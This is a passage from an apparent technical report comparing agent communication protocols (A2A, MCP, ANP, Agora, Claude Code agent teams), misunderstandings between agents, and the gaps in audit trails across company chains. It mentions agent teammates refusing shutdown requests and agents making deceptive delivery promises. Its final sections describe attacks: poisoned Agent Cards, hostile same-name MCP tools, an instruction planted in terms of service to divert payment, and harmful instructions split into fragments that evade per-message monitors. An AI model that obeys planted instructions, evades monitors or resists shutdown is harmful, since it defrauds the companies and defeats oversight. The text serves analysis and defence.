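The headers repeat the operation and the tool's name, so a gateway can route the request without parsing its body. If a server needs to connect several calls, it issues its own identifier. In Jaiswal's example, a shop's first tool call returns a basket number, and the model includes that number in the calls that add shipping and confirm the order. Jaiswal prefers this to sessions because the model can see the number and reason about it. However, the model also has to copy the number correctly, which it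 never had to do with a hidden session identifier.

Long jobs use an optional extension called Tasks, which was an experimental part of the core protocol until the revision described in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) moved it out. A server that supports the extension can answer a tool call with a task identifier, a status and a suggested polling interval. The client then calls `tasks/get` until the task is completed, failed or cancelled. If the server needs an answer first, it sets the task to `input_required` and the client replies through `tasks/update`. As in A2A, the client can ask for cancellation but cannot force it.

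A2A added its `ListTasks` operation in March 2026, but MCP removed its equivalent, `tasks/list`, in July. After a crash, a planning agent can therefore return to its MCP tasks only if it saved their identifiers.

The revision also stopped clients from resuming a broken response stream. If the connection fails before the answer arrives, the client must send the request again under a new identifier. Resending delays a price lookup by a second or two, but it can duplicate a booking, which is the same risk as with a lost A2A request.

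MCP's logins follow OAuth and OpenID Connect, which A2A also supports. The `clientInfo` field alone is not proof of a client's identity, since the client writes its own name there. Anbiaee and colleagues point out that MCP also doesn't require a client to verify which provider a tool comes from. They tested clients connected to several servers at once and measured how often a call ran the wrong provider's tool under different rules for choosing between providers. If two freight companies offered `route_freight`, the manufacturer's order could go to the one it had no contract with.

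Model Context Protocol's logging feature, through which servers send log messages to clients, is also deprecated. The recommended replacements are OpenTelemetry, a general standard for monitoring software, or a program's ordinary error output. The feature will keep working for at least a year.

### Identity without a central registry

Under A2A, somebody at the logistics company had to give the manufacturer a key before the planning agent could use the logistics agent. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) tries to let agents make first contact without that step, and without a central registry to confirm their identities. It uses decentralised identifiers, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, each of which points to a document that lists public keys. The planning agent signs its request with a private key, and the logistics agent looks up the planning agent's document and checks the signature.

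The protocol has three layers, according to Anbiaee and colleagues. The lowest handles identity and encrypts messages end to end. In the middle layer, agents can negotiate which communication standard to use. The top layer covers discovery, descriptions of what agents can do, and the work itself. An agent submits a search, receives a list of candidates, reads their description files and then sends an authenticated request.

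The search still needs an index, and whoever runs the index decides which agents appear in it. Few of the nine protocols that Sander and colleagues classified use decentralised discovery. Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), which appeared in the summer of 2026, focuses on discovery. It was written by people at Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The *ARD Specification* defines a common search call for agents, tools and other services. This call could supply the registry interface that A2A lacks, but the specification leaves open who should run the registries.

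As with a signed Agent Card, a valid signature only ties the message to a key. It doesn't show that the sender is a pump manufacturer, or that the manufacturer has authorised an order for 5,000 euros. Anyone can create a new identifier, so a company that blocks an identifier after a fraud may end up dealing with the same people under a new one. The logistics company would probably want a contract before it sends a lorry to Rotterdam, and it could hand over an A2A key at the same time. ANP's identifiers seem most useful for small transactions between strangers who wouldn't bother with a contract. But the encryption makes oversight harder, because an intermediary that carries the messages between the two companies cannot inspect them.

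### Formats that the agents negotiate

Agora addresses three conflicting aims, which its designers call the agent communication trilemma. A protocol should handle many kinds of message, use little compute, and take little human work to adopt. Natural language is versatile and easy to adopt, but a language model has to read and write every message. A fixed format takes little compute to process, but a programmer must first build it into both systems. Agora lets agents use a fixed format for frequent exchanges and natural language for rare ones.

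Suppose the manufacturer asks for freight quotes two hundred times a month. At first the planning agent writes each request in English, and the logistics agent's model reads it and replies. Since the requests are nearly identical, the planning agent proposes a format with fields for the origin, the destination and the number of crates. The logistics agent answers that it also needs the weight in kilograms and a delivery time. They settle on a *Protocol Document*, a written description of the format:

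```
Freight quote, version 1
Request: from_postcode, to_postcode, crates, weight_kg,
         deliver_by (date and time in Zurich)
Reply:   price_eur, arrival (date and time in Zurich)
For anything else, write in English.
```

The document gets a unique identifier. Each agent's model then writes a short program that produces and reads messages in this format. From then on, the planning agent sends the document's identifier with the data, and the two programs handle the exchange without calling a model. When the manufacturer later has to ship a pump that still contains hazardous fluid, the format has no field for that information, so the agents return to English. A third company can adopt the same document, even if it has never dealt with the first two, because Agora needs no central authority to store or distribute it.

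Whether this saves money depends on repetition. Let *N* be the cost of negotiating the format and writing the programs, *L* the cost of one exchange in natural language, and *R* the cost of one exchange in the agreed format. Over *n* exchanges, the format is cheaper if

*N* + *nR* < *nL*, that is, if *n* > *N*/(*L* − *R*).

Marro and colleagues introduced Agora in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (2024). It lets agents negotiate a structured format for requests they would otherwise make in natural language. As an invented example, if the negotiation costs 10 cents, an exchange in English costs 2 cents and a structured one costs almost nothing, the format saves money from the sixth exchange. In the paper's simulated network of 100 agents, Agora cost about a fifth as much as natural language alone. That result depends on the models and prices of 2024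 and on how often the simulated agents repeated the same kinds of request. If prices fall, the format still saves money after enough exchanges, but a company may care less about saving a fraction of a cent.

Agora's design assumes that agents cooperate, as Anbiaee and colleagues note, and defines no explicit threat model. A logistics agent could propose a document in which a missing deadline means "within ten days", and the planning agent might accept it. An honest mistake in the program a model wrote could also affect all two hundred quotes, whereas misreading one English request affects only one. People can easily read the document above, but the method doesn't guarantee that they could read every format agents might agree on.

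### Collaboration tools inside one product

Companies whose agents all run in one product can skip interoperability. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an experimental feature called agent teams, in which several copies of the program work together. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, each agent has a mailbox, which is a JSON file on the user's computer, and other agents send it messages by writing to that file. A second file lists the team's members. Tasks on a shared list can be marked pending, in progress or completed, but not failed.

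The user can open any teammate's transcript, message the teammate directly or stop it, which is far more than the manufacturer can do with the logistics agent. But some of the controls are weaker than their names suggest. A teammate in planning mode sends its plan to the lead agent for approval, but the software approves the plan on arrival, without the lead reviewing it. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission prompts. When the lead asks a teammate to shut down, the teammate can refuse and explain why. Once a user has switched the feature on, a team can form without the user asking for one.

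When the session ends, the software deletes the team's configuration directory, including the mailboxes. The task list and transcripts stay on the computer for a period the user can set. Someone who wants to reconstruct a conversation a week later would therefore have to use the transcripts of the agents that took part.

### The five designs compared

| Protocol or tool | How a client finds the agent | How an agent proves its identity | Who fixes the message format | Tracked state of work | Required record |
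|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | Agent Card at a known domain, a registry, or manual entry | Login method named in the card; signed cards are optional | The protocol fixes the outer structure; the companies agree on the data | Yes | None |
| MCP | Configured address or directory | OAuth or OpenID Connect login; the client states its own name | The protocol fixes the outer structure; the server's schema fixes the arguments | Only with the Tasks extension | None |
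| ANP | Search, then description files | Signature checked through a decentralised identifier | The agents can negotiate it | Depends on the application protocol | None in the core design |
| Agora | Left to other protocols | Left to other protocols | The agents, in a Protocol Document | Only if the document defines one | None for messages |
| Claude Code agent teams | Local file that lists the members | Name in that file | Anthropic | Yes, three states | None; local transcripts and task lists stay for a set period |

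These designs can also appear in the same delegation chain. The planning agent might give the logistics agent a task under A2A, and the logistics agent might then call the customs vendor's agent as an MCP tool. The customs vendor receives the A2A task identifier only if the logistics company's developers add it to the call. Sander and colleagues think such combinations will last and expect a stack of layered protocols, because no single protocol is likely to satisfy all three aims in Agora's trilemma.

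The table doesn't cover whether agents understand one another, because the protocols do little to ensure it. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 protocols and found increasingly mature support for delivering and structuring messages, but most offered only limited ways to clarify a request or verify that both sides understood it the same way. Developers usually handle this with prompts or application-specific code.

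### How many companies use them

The most quoted figure for A2A is the Linux Foundation's count of more than 150 supporting organisations in April 2026, up from more than 50 a year earlier. The foundation also reports support on the cloud platforms of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. It does not report how many agents are live or how many tasks they have completed, so the count may include organisations that endorse A2A but do not use it.

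A much less favorable figure appears in a picture caption in Rijo's article of November 2026, which reads "only 5 of 22 AI firms use it". The caption is no basis for estimating adoption without its source, because it doesn't name the firms, define "use" or cite a survey, and no published count behind it has been found. The article appeared on a marketing news site, so the 22 might be advertising companies, but that is a guess. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't contradict the foundation's figure of 150, which is a total with no denominator rather than a share of a group.

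A survey of public websites provides firmer evidence. On 20 November 2026, ProbeLab, a company that measures how network protocols behave in practice, checked the million or so most popular domains. It looked for seven kinds of published information that help agents find services, including A2A cards and ANP descriptions. *Measuring the Agentic Web, Part 1* (Davis, 2026) reports that 1,340 of 999,976 domains, about one in 750, had at least one valid entry. Of these, 782 had only a general catalogue of programming interfaces that linked to something for agents. The other 558 used a format made specifically for agents. A2A cards are one such format, so at most 558 domains, or roughly one in 1,800, published a valid card where the survey looked.

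That is a small number, but the survey could not detect agents inside company networks or in private registries, or cards at unusual paths, such as Vectara's. It would miss internal uses like Eon's, which connects parts of the company's own assistant through A2A and needs no public card. The survey is good evidence that few popular websites invite unfamiliar agents to contact them through A2A, but much weaker evidence about use between companies that already know each other.

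MCP's figures are larger, but they come from Anthropic, which invented the protocol. Its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of the protocol's development kits at more than 400 million a month, four times the number at the start of the year. Automated systems download the same package each time they rebuild a program, so the number of developers must be far smaller. Anthropic also lists more than 950 MCP servers in Claude's directory and says millions of people use them every day. For Agora and ANP, Anbiaee and colleagues report only that practical integration has begun.

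These figures don't show how many MCP tools pass work to an agent. The number could be considerable, given how widely MCP is used and the advertising industry's reference agents. A company that wants to know where its agents delegate work should examine their tool calls as well as their A2A traffic.

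## How agents trained on different data interpret the same message

With any of these protocols, an agent can receive a message intact and still misread it. Agents built on differently trained models may misread each other more often, because each model fills the gaps in a request with what its own training makes likely. But two copies of the same model also misread each other, so different training can explain only part of the problem.

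### Three layers of an exchange

In their April 2026 survey of 18 protocols, Yuan and colleagues compare agents with people in conversation and divide an exchange into three layers. The *communication layer* delivers the message, which requires a connection, encryption and a way to recover if the connection drops. The *syntactic layer* gives the message a form that both sides can parse, such as A2A's parts and task states. The *semantic layer* concerns whether both sides understand the message the same way. In their example, a customer asks a human travel agent for a flight to Springfield, and the travel agent asks whether that means Illinois or Massachusetts. Software with only the two lower layers could receive and parse the request, then book a flight to either city.

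Yuan and colleagues' survey rates each protocol's support for three functions of the semantic layer as full, partial or little, based mainly on the official specifications. *Clarification* means asking about an unclear request. *Context alignment* means keeping a shared picture of the conversation and translating between the two sides' terms, such as different units or time zones. *Verification* means checking that a plan or result does what the request intended. MCP got the lowest mark for all three functions, while A2A, Agora and the smaller protocol PXP were among the few with explicit support for clarification.

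These marks describe what a protocol provides, not how agents use it. A2A lets a remote agent pause a task to ask which Springfield the client means, but the agent's model must first detect the ambiguity. An agent that doesn't consider Springfield, Massachusetts, can follow the protocol correctly and still book the wrong flight. MCP's mark also seems slightly too low now, since a server with the Tasks extension can stop and ask the client for input.

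### What "by Friday" leaves open

The manufacturer's request to move 40 crates from Rotterdam to Zurich "by Friday" passes every format check. Suppose the planning agent means that the Zurich warehouse must have the crates before it closes at four. The logistics agent could plausibly read the request differently in three ways:

| Question | Planning agent's reading | Logistics agent's reading |
|---|---|---|
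| When does Friday end? | 16:00 in Zurich | 23:59 UTC, the clock on its servers |
| What counts as delivered? | Unloaded and signed for at the warehouse | Arrived at the Zurich rail terminal |
| What may give way? | The price | The date, if keeping to it costs much more |

In December, 23:59 UTC on Friday is 00:59 on Saturday in Zurich. The logistics agent could therefore book a train that reaches the terminal at 20:00 on Friday and, by its own reading of the message, correctly mark the task COMPLETED. Both companies' records would contain the same words. An agent that asks whether rail is worth another 310 euros would settle the third question but might never raise the other two.

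The companies can close these gaps by adding structured data to the message:

```json
{
  "deliverBy": "2026-12-11T16:00:00+01:00",
  "deliveredWhen": "unloaded and signed for at the Zurich warehouse",
  "dateMaySlip": false,
  "maxExtraCostEur": 400
}
```

This is valid A2A, but someone had to foresee each ambiguity and agree on a field for it. The fields still don't specify what happens if 39 crates arrive on time and one stays in Rotterdam. Asking about every such case would avoid the errors, but an agent that asks twenty questions before it books a lorry would be little improvement over booking by phone.

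### Private beliefs and public commitments

Researchers argued about what determines the meaning of a message long before language models. FIPA defined messages by the sender's beliefs and intentions. Munindar Singh, a computer scientist, objected in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998) that nobody outside an agent can check what it believes. A standard for independent companies is of limited use if no one can tell when a program violates it. An auditor testing compliance with FIPA's definition would have to inspect the agent's program, which its owner may not allow, and decide which part of it counts as a belief.

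Singh's alternative was to define messages by the public commitments they create. Later work on this approach writes a commitment as

C(*x*, *y*, *p*, *q*),

which means that agent *x* owes it to agent *y* to bring about *q* if *p* becomes true. In the shipment, *x* is the logistics agent and *y* the planning agent. Let *p* be "the manufacturer accepts the price of 1,240 euros" and *q* be "the warehouse signs for 40 crates by 16:00 on Friday". Once the manufacturer accepts the price, the logistics agent owes the delivery unconditionally. A delivery note signed before four discharges the commitment. If there is no note by then, the logistics agent has broken it, whatever it believed. An auditor needs only the messages, the note and a clock.

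This suits opaque agents well. The case for it is stronger with language models than it was in 1998, because a programmer could have given an older agent an explicit list of beliefs, which a language model doesn't have. A language model's chain of thought may give its operator some evidence of what it intended, but the other company normally can't read it. A2A requires neither kind of definition and has no standard field for an agent's commitments, so the companies have to put them in a data part or a contract.

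Commitments don't remove the problem of interpretation, since both sides must still agree on what *q* means. An overseer also can't detect a broken promise until it falls due. Until four on Friday, an agent that promised delivery while knowing that every train was full looks the same as one that expected to deliver. To catch the deception earlier, an overseer needs evidence of what the agent knew, which Singh considered unavailable to outsiders.

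### How often misunderstandings cause failures

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to count such failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They examined 1,642 recorded runs of seven multi-agent toolkits and attributed 32.3% of failures to "inter-agent misalignment"; in a subset of 210 runs, the share was 36.9%. *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark built on these failures, defines the category as agents failing to correctly track, interpret or respond to one another's roles, knowledge or intentions.

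The category also covers an agent whose action contradicts its own reasoning, which can happen even if it understood every message. So a third is probably closer to a ceiling for misreadings in those systems than to an estimate. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes a larger figure from the same research, 79%, but this also counts specification failures, many of which begin with how people set up the system. The toolkits and models are now old, and each system ran under a single operator. The conclusion that holds up best is that better message formats alone would not solve the problem.

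An experiment from October 2026 resembles the shipment case much more closely. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, gave each agent its own principal, private documents and login details, and let the agents communicate only through messages. They studied more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, ranging from legal work to contract negotiation, with recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. They identified 20 kinds of failure in these runs.

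Some of these match the problem with "by Friday". When agents delegated part of a job, they often dropped, narrowed or widened a constraint, such as a price ceiling or a required approval. In other runs, two agents filed conflicting records of the same events. Agents that avoided this compared their wording line by line before filing. The researchers found no systematic effect on outcomes when they replaced A2A with a direct relay, which fits the view that the lower layers were not the main difficulty.

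The agents were also poor at catching errors. Some repeated a calculation, but no agent in any run went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Noticing a contradiction did not always help. A merchant told one shopping agent that new stock would take 18 days, but a warehouse list showed units available. The agent noted the conflict and gave up on the purchase anyway. Checks happened only where the scenario's rules required them, such as an automatic comparison of two results.

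Shekkizhar and colleagues relied heavily on AI tools to label the failures and used different agent software for each company's models. They therefore claim to show which failures occur, not how often. Because the software differed, their results also can't separate the effects of different training from those of different software.

### Pairs and teams of different models

Researchers can study the effect of different training by giving the same task to matched teams, some with copies of one model and others with several models. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) used mazes to test 32 models alone and in pairs with a copy of themselves, and a selection of them in mixed pairs. Each agent in a pair received a map of the same six-by-six maze with about half the squares hidden, a different half for each agent. The agents had to agree on every move, but could describe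 the maze however they liked. If the shortest route has length *a* and the pair stops at distance *b* from the goal, its score is (*a* − *b*)/*a*, so a pair that reaches the goal scores 1.

Almost every model did worse with a copy of itself than alone. In one dialogue, two copies of Grok 3 used different conventions despite their identical training. One gave positions as row and column, and the other read them as column and row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so the agents had no early sign of the mistake.

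Conflicts were more common in mixed pairs than in same-model pairs. After accounting for model strength and other factors, the odds of a conflict in a same-model pair were 0.60 times those in a mixed pair. For instance, if half of mixed dialogues contained a conflict, about 37% of same-model dialogues would. However, a conflict is not always a bad sign, since the two copies of Grok 3 misunderstood each other without noticing. In another dialogue, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly objected to a move by Grok 3 Mini. Grok then compared their maps until Gemini found its error.

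The order of speaking also affected the score. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 spoke first, it set out a coordinate system and asked for the information it lacked, but when it spoke second, it partly copied its partner's looser style. For the shipment, this suggests that the agent that is better at defining terms should write the first message, although the client always opens an A2A exchange.

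Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, tested longer cooperation in a survival game. Three agents gather materials, build and fight, and some tasks succeed only if several agents act in the same step. The researchers formed six teams of three different models and compared each team's score with the average its models achieved in single-model teams. All six mixed teams did worse on tasks that needed coordination, by an average of 3.3 percentage points. On the game's other tasks, they scored an average of 1.1 points higher.

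The loss may partly reflect weak members, because a task that needs three agents can fail if one can't do its part. But this doesn't explain the worst result. A team of Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Gemma models, all from Google, earned 5.0% of the available coordination reward, although the weakest of the three earned 8.8% in a team of its own copies. The mixed team earned 8.6% when its agents exchanged roles in the game. Tessera and colleagues suggest that mixed teams may have trouble aligning how they communicate or how far ahead they plan. They call the evidence initial because they tested only six teams in one game.

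Diversity looks more useful in medicine. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, had three "doctor" agents discuss a case while a fourth agent supervised and gave the final list of diagnoses. The doctors were either three copies of one model or one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers used 498 rare-disease cases and 165 difficult cases from medical journals:

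| Share of cases solved | Best single model | Best one-vendor team | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare diseases, correct diagnosis ranked first | 37.6% | 36.6% | 39.3% |
| Rare diseases, correct diagnosis in top ten | 56.4% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Journal cases, correct diagnosis ranked first | 32.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |
| Journal cases, correct diagnosis in top five | 46.1% | 47.9% | 49.1% |

The mixed team led on every measure, but some of the margins are tiny. It ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 of the journal cases, compared with 59 for the best one-vendor team. The top-ten result for rare diseases is firmer. Discussion among copies of the same model could make results worse. In one set of 88 rare-disease cases, Gemini alone listed the correct diagnosis in 62, while three copies of it did so in 52. The researchers think copies may reinforce one another's errors.

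Mixed teams also failed on some cases that a baseline system solved. These made up 6.8% to 14.1% of all cases in three of the four data sets, and sometimes the team failed because the other agents had outvoted a correct one. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) similarly reports that teams performed 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their best member, even when the researchers told them who the expert was, because they compromised instead of deferring. Compromising also made the teams harder for a hostile member to mislead.

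These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ. Every doctor agent saw the whole case and could have answered alone, so an agent that misread a colleague still had the patient's details. The team most needed members who made different mistakes. In the maze, each agent held information that the other lacked, and a misread coordinate could ruin the route. The shipment is more like the maze, because only the manufacturer knows when its warehouse closes and only the logistics company knows which trains have space. Checking the finished customs declaration against the packing list for the manufacturer would be more like diagnosis, and a model from another vendor would probably be the better choice for that job.

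### Conventions that arise among agents

Agents that interact repeatedly might settle on a shared usage without anyone planning it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. In each round, the program paired agents at random from a population of 24, and each agent chose one of ten letters. If the two letters matched, both agents gained 100 points; if not, both lost 50. An agent could see only its own last five encounters, and its instructions did not mention a wider population.

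For three of the four models tested, all agents in a population were using the same letter by about round 15, while the fourth, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement. The favoured letter differed between models, which suggests that agent groups with different training could settle on different conventions for the same thing.

A test of one agent might not reveal which convention its group will adopt. Choosing between the letters Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history picked M 50.8% of the time, not significantly different from an even split. By the third encounter, the share had risen to 56.3%, because the agent reacted unevenly to mirror-image histories. After playing M against a partner's Q and then Q against a partner's M, it chose M 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped throughout, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Repeated encounters amplified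 this asymmetry until whole populations leaned towards M.

Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a rival letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter. When the share needed is near 2%, a few faulty or malicious agents could change how a whole group communicates.

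Each population in the study used only one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether groups that mix models converge. The results give some reason for optimism, because a Llama 3.1 agent whose first choice failed to match switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time. But the agents in the game learned immediately whether they had matched, while the planning and logistics agents might not discover that they meant different things by "Friday" until the crates reached a locked warehouse.

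## What the record of a permitted exchange shows and omits

Suppose the customs declaration for the crates stuck at the Swiss border gives their weight as 1,984 kilograms, but the scales show 900. All three companies used only the connections they had set up for the purpose. An investigator at the manufacturer has to find out where the wrong figure came from. Since 900 kilograms is 1,984 pounds, a weight in pounds probably lost its unit somewhere in the chain, but the figures don't show where.

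### Three logs and the identifiers that link them

Each company can keep a log of its own part of the work. If the logistics agent reached the customs agent through A2A, the logs might contain the following:

| Company | What its log can contain | Task identifiers in it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The request for 900 kg, the planning agent's reasoning, the booking that came back | `task-408` |
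| Logistics company | The same request, its own agent's reasoning and tool calls, the message to the customs agent | `task-408` and `task-77` |
| Customs vendor | The message from the logistics agent, its own agent's reasoning, the declaration | `task-77` |

The task number changes because, under the A2A Protocol specification, the server creates the identifier for every new task and the client cannot propose one. If the logistics agent had put `task-408` in its request to the customs vendor as the task ID, the vendor's server would have had to return an error, since it has no such task. So only the logistics company holds both numbers. If it didn't record that `task-408` led to `task-77`, the investigator must match the two by time and content, which is easy for one unusual shipment but much harder when the vendor files two hundred similar declarations a day.

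The context identifier, `ctx-zurich`, could in principle stay the same along the whole chain. A remote agent may accept a context identifier from its client, and if it can't, it must reject the request rather than substitute its own. But under the specification, clients should not supply one unless they understand how the server will use it, so many developers will probably let each server generate a new one. The logistics company could also copy the old identifiers into the message's free-form metadata field, but the customs vendor isn't required to keep them.

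Even the part of the record that two companies share may be incomplete. The remote agent decides which messages to store in a task's history, and it may leave out transient status messages or anything sent before the task existed. A client that loses its streaming connection can also miss messages. When the manufacturer retrieves `task-408` on Monday, it may therefore get only part of Thursday's conversation.

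It may also get nothing, because servers can delete finished tasks. Ghumare points out that the default task store in A2A's software keeps tasks in memory, so a restart erases them unless developers have connected a database. The project's *Security Guide* for its .NET toolkit leaves production storage to the application's developer.

The specification recommends audit trails for sensitive operations but does not require them. It also tells developers to log as little personal data as they can, and to keep credentials out of logs unless logging them is necessary and they are protected. This advice is sensible, but a cautious developer who follows it might discard the record of what the agents exchanged, which an investigator would need.

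### How a trace follows a request

A *trace* is a set of linked records that lets a reader follow one request through several systems. Each record in it is a *span*, which covers one operation, such as the call to the customs agent, and gives its start, its end and the span that triggered it. To link spans on different computers, software sends a short label along with the request. The usual format is Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, whose main field is `traceparent`:

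```
Planning agent to logistics agent
traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01

Logistics agent to customs agent
traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-b9c7c989f97918e1-01
```

The long number identifies the trace and stays the same at every hop, while the shorter number after it identifies the sender's span and changes each time. When the customs vendor's software receives the second label, it opens its own span and stores `b9c7c989f97918e1` as the parent. Anyone who later collects all the spans with the same trace number can arrange them into a tree. The final `01` means that the sender may have recorded its span.

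The trace number avoids the problem with task identifiers because the customs vendor receives the same number the manufacturer generated. But every company along the way has to pass it on. A2A runs over ordinary web requests, so the trace number can travel in a header without any special A2A field. The A2A Project's 2025 guidance, *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, recommends that clients and servers forward these headers and log them together with the task identifiers. *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, the version in use in March 2026, still only recommends this, so a logistics agent that drops the header can conform fully to the protocol.

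MCP needs a different place for the label because an MCP client may communicate with a program on the same computer without any web request. Toolkits had already begun to put the label in the message's `_meta` field, but the specification did not standardize the names until its July 2026 revision, whose changelog lists this among the minor changes. The standard names are `traceparent`, `tracestate` for data specific to one monitoring product, and `baggage` for other notes that should travel with the request.

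A trace depends on different developers' software using the same field names. Names in `_meta` normally carry a prefix, so one developer might have written `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` while another developer's software looked for plain `traceparent`. The Model Context Protocol proposal to fix the names warns that this mismatch would break traces. With common names, according to the maintainers' release-candidate post, a trace can follow a tool call from the application through the server to whatever the server calls next. The same revision makes gateway logs more dependable, because servers must reject a request if its headers and body don't match. A gateway that logs only the tool name in the header will at least record which tool the client asked for.

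*Add basic OpenTelemetry tracing for client and server requests* (Kludex, 2026) added tracing to MCP's Python toolkit, which passes the label on by default but records spans only if the user has set up a recording system. A2A's Java toolkit offers tracing as a separate module, and according to *OpenTelemetry Integration for A2A*, capturing the content of requests and responses is a further option. A trace could therefore show that the logistics agent called the customs agent at 14:02 and got a reply three seconds later without an error, but omit both weights.

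Someone must also bring the spans together. According to the documentation for Openlayer, a monitoring service, two A2A agents can share a trace number automatically, and a developer who exports both agents' records to the same service sees a single trace. Three companies with separate customers may not want to pool their records this way. The shared number still helps because the manufacturer can ask the logistics company for everything it holds under `4bf92f35…` instead of describing a shipment.

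### Where the trail stops

Without that help, the manufacturer's evidence ends at the logistics company's reply. The manufacturer's log contains a correct request for 900 kilograms and a task marked COMPLETED. Because the logistics agent is opaque, the log doesn't record what that agent told the customs agent.

Suppose the logistics company agrees to help. It might send its spans but withhold its agent's reasoning because it mentions another customer's rates. The spans show that the agent looked up the shipment in a freight system and then called the customs vendor. After some persuasion, the company also releases the message its agent sent: "40 crates of pump parts, total weight 1,984." The freight system stores weights in pounds, but the logistics agent left out the unit, so the customs agent assumed kilograms. Tracing the error required records from both companies and the logistics company's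 voluntary cooperation.

A single overseer with access to all three logs would have found it faster. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, notes that a broad view of a system can make a failure easier to detect and attribute, but concentrates sensitive information in one place. Whoever held all three logs here would have the hauliers' rates, the manufacturer's customer addresses and possibly the agents' prompts. The review also counts monitoring services among the shared components that an attacker might control, and a successful attacker could read or alter these logs.

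### The chance that a chain is complete

Longer chains are more likely to contain a gap. Let *p* be the probability that a company keeps a usable record of its hop, and *k* the number of hops. If the hops are independent, the probability of a complete record is

*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ᵏ.

| Probability of a record at each hop | 2 hops | 5 hops | 10 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
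| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

These values of *p* are assumed, not measured. If the companies record 90% of hops (*p* = 0.9), about 40% of five-hop chains have at least one gap. To get complete records for 95% of such chains, each company would need to record about 99% of its hops.

A gap does more damage if task identifiers are the only links. The investigator then starts at the first hop and must stop at the first missing record, because that record held the next identifier. On average, she can follow

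*p* + *p*² + … + *p*ᵏ

hops. For *p* = 0.9 and five hops, this comes to about 3.7, although an average of 4.5 records exist. A shared trace number lets her search for the later records directly, provided that the company with the gap forwarded the label. MCP's Python toolkit can do this even while recording is off.

The hops are often not independent. If one company runs all five on the same logging system, the records may survive or disappear together, and the probability of a complete chain rises to 0.9. At the other extreme, gaps never occur together, so their probabilities add up and the chance of a complete chain falls to 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Whatever the dependence, the probability *P* of a complete chain lies within these limits:

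max(0, 1 − *k*(1 − *p*)) ≤ *P* ≤ *p*.

Some of this dependence is deliberate. Companies often save storage by recording only a sample of traces, and the last two digits of the label let later hops follow the first company's choice about which traces to record. This produces complete chains for the sampled traces and no record of the others. The sample is useful for measuring delays, but it doesn't help if the stuck crates fall outside it.

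Gaps may also be more common in the chains that someone later needs to investigate. A crash that ruins a task can wipe the in-memory store that held its history, so a company that measured *p* during normal operation would overestimate its chances of explaining a failure. An attacker who can choose the route might send the work through an agent that keeps no log, and the average would then be a poor guide to that chain.

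### Complete records that mislead

A complete and accurate record can still lead an investigator to the wrong conclusion, for example when an Agent Card is false. If a fraudulent broker copies the name and skills of a real customs agent into its own card, the logistics agent may choose the broker. The log will then show an ordinary card, a valid login and a completed task. A signature would not expose the fraud, because the broker can sign its own card. Ghumare also warns of poisoned cards, whose text is meant to influence the model that reads them.

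Anbiaee and colleagues found a related confusion in their laboratory test of MCP, in which a legitimate server and a hostile one offered a payment tool under the same name. When the client took the first match, the hostile tool ran in all 100 trials if its server was listed first and in none if it was listed second. When the client compared descriptions, the hostile tool ran in all 100 trials if its description contained signs of trustworthiness and the legitimate tool's did not. When the descriptions were identical and the client chose at random, the hostile tool ran in 52 of 100 trials.

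That last result is about what a coin toss would give, so the experiment demonstrates a missing check more than a sophisticated attack. The researchers logged which server ran each call, but if a company logged only the tool's name, its entries would be identical for the right provider and the wrong one.

Instructions planted in a returned result are harder to trace. Suppose a haulier's terms of service contain an instruction for any AI agent that reads them to send payment to a different account. The logistics agent summarises the terms, and another agent pays the invoice using the account number in the summary. The log includes every event, and each looks normal by itself, but the summary does not show that the account number came from the haulier's terms rather than from the logistics company.

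Yang and colleagues describe laboratory work on this pattern, which researchers call control-flow hijacking. Honest agents passed along outside content until it reached an agent that could run code or send email. Each handoff could look valid to the agent that received it, and the violation became clear only when someone traced the content's origin across the whole run. In other experiments, researchers split a harmful instruction into fragments that looked less suspicious separately and took effect only when an agent combined them. A monitor that checks one message at a time could approve every fragment.

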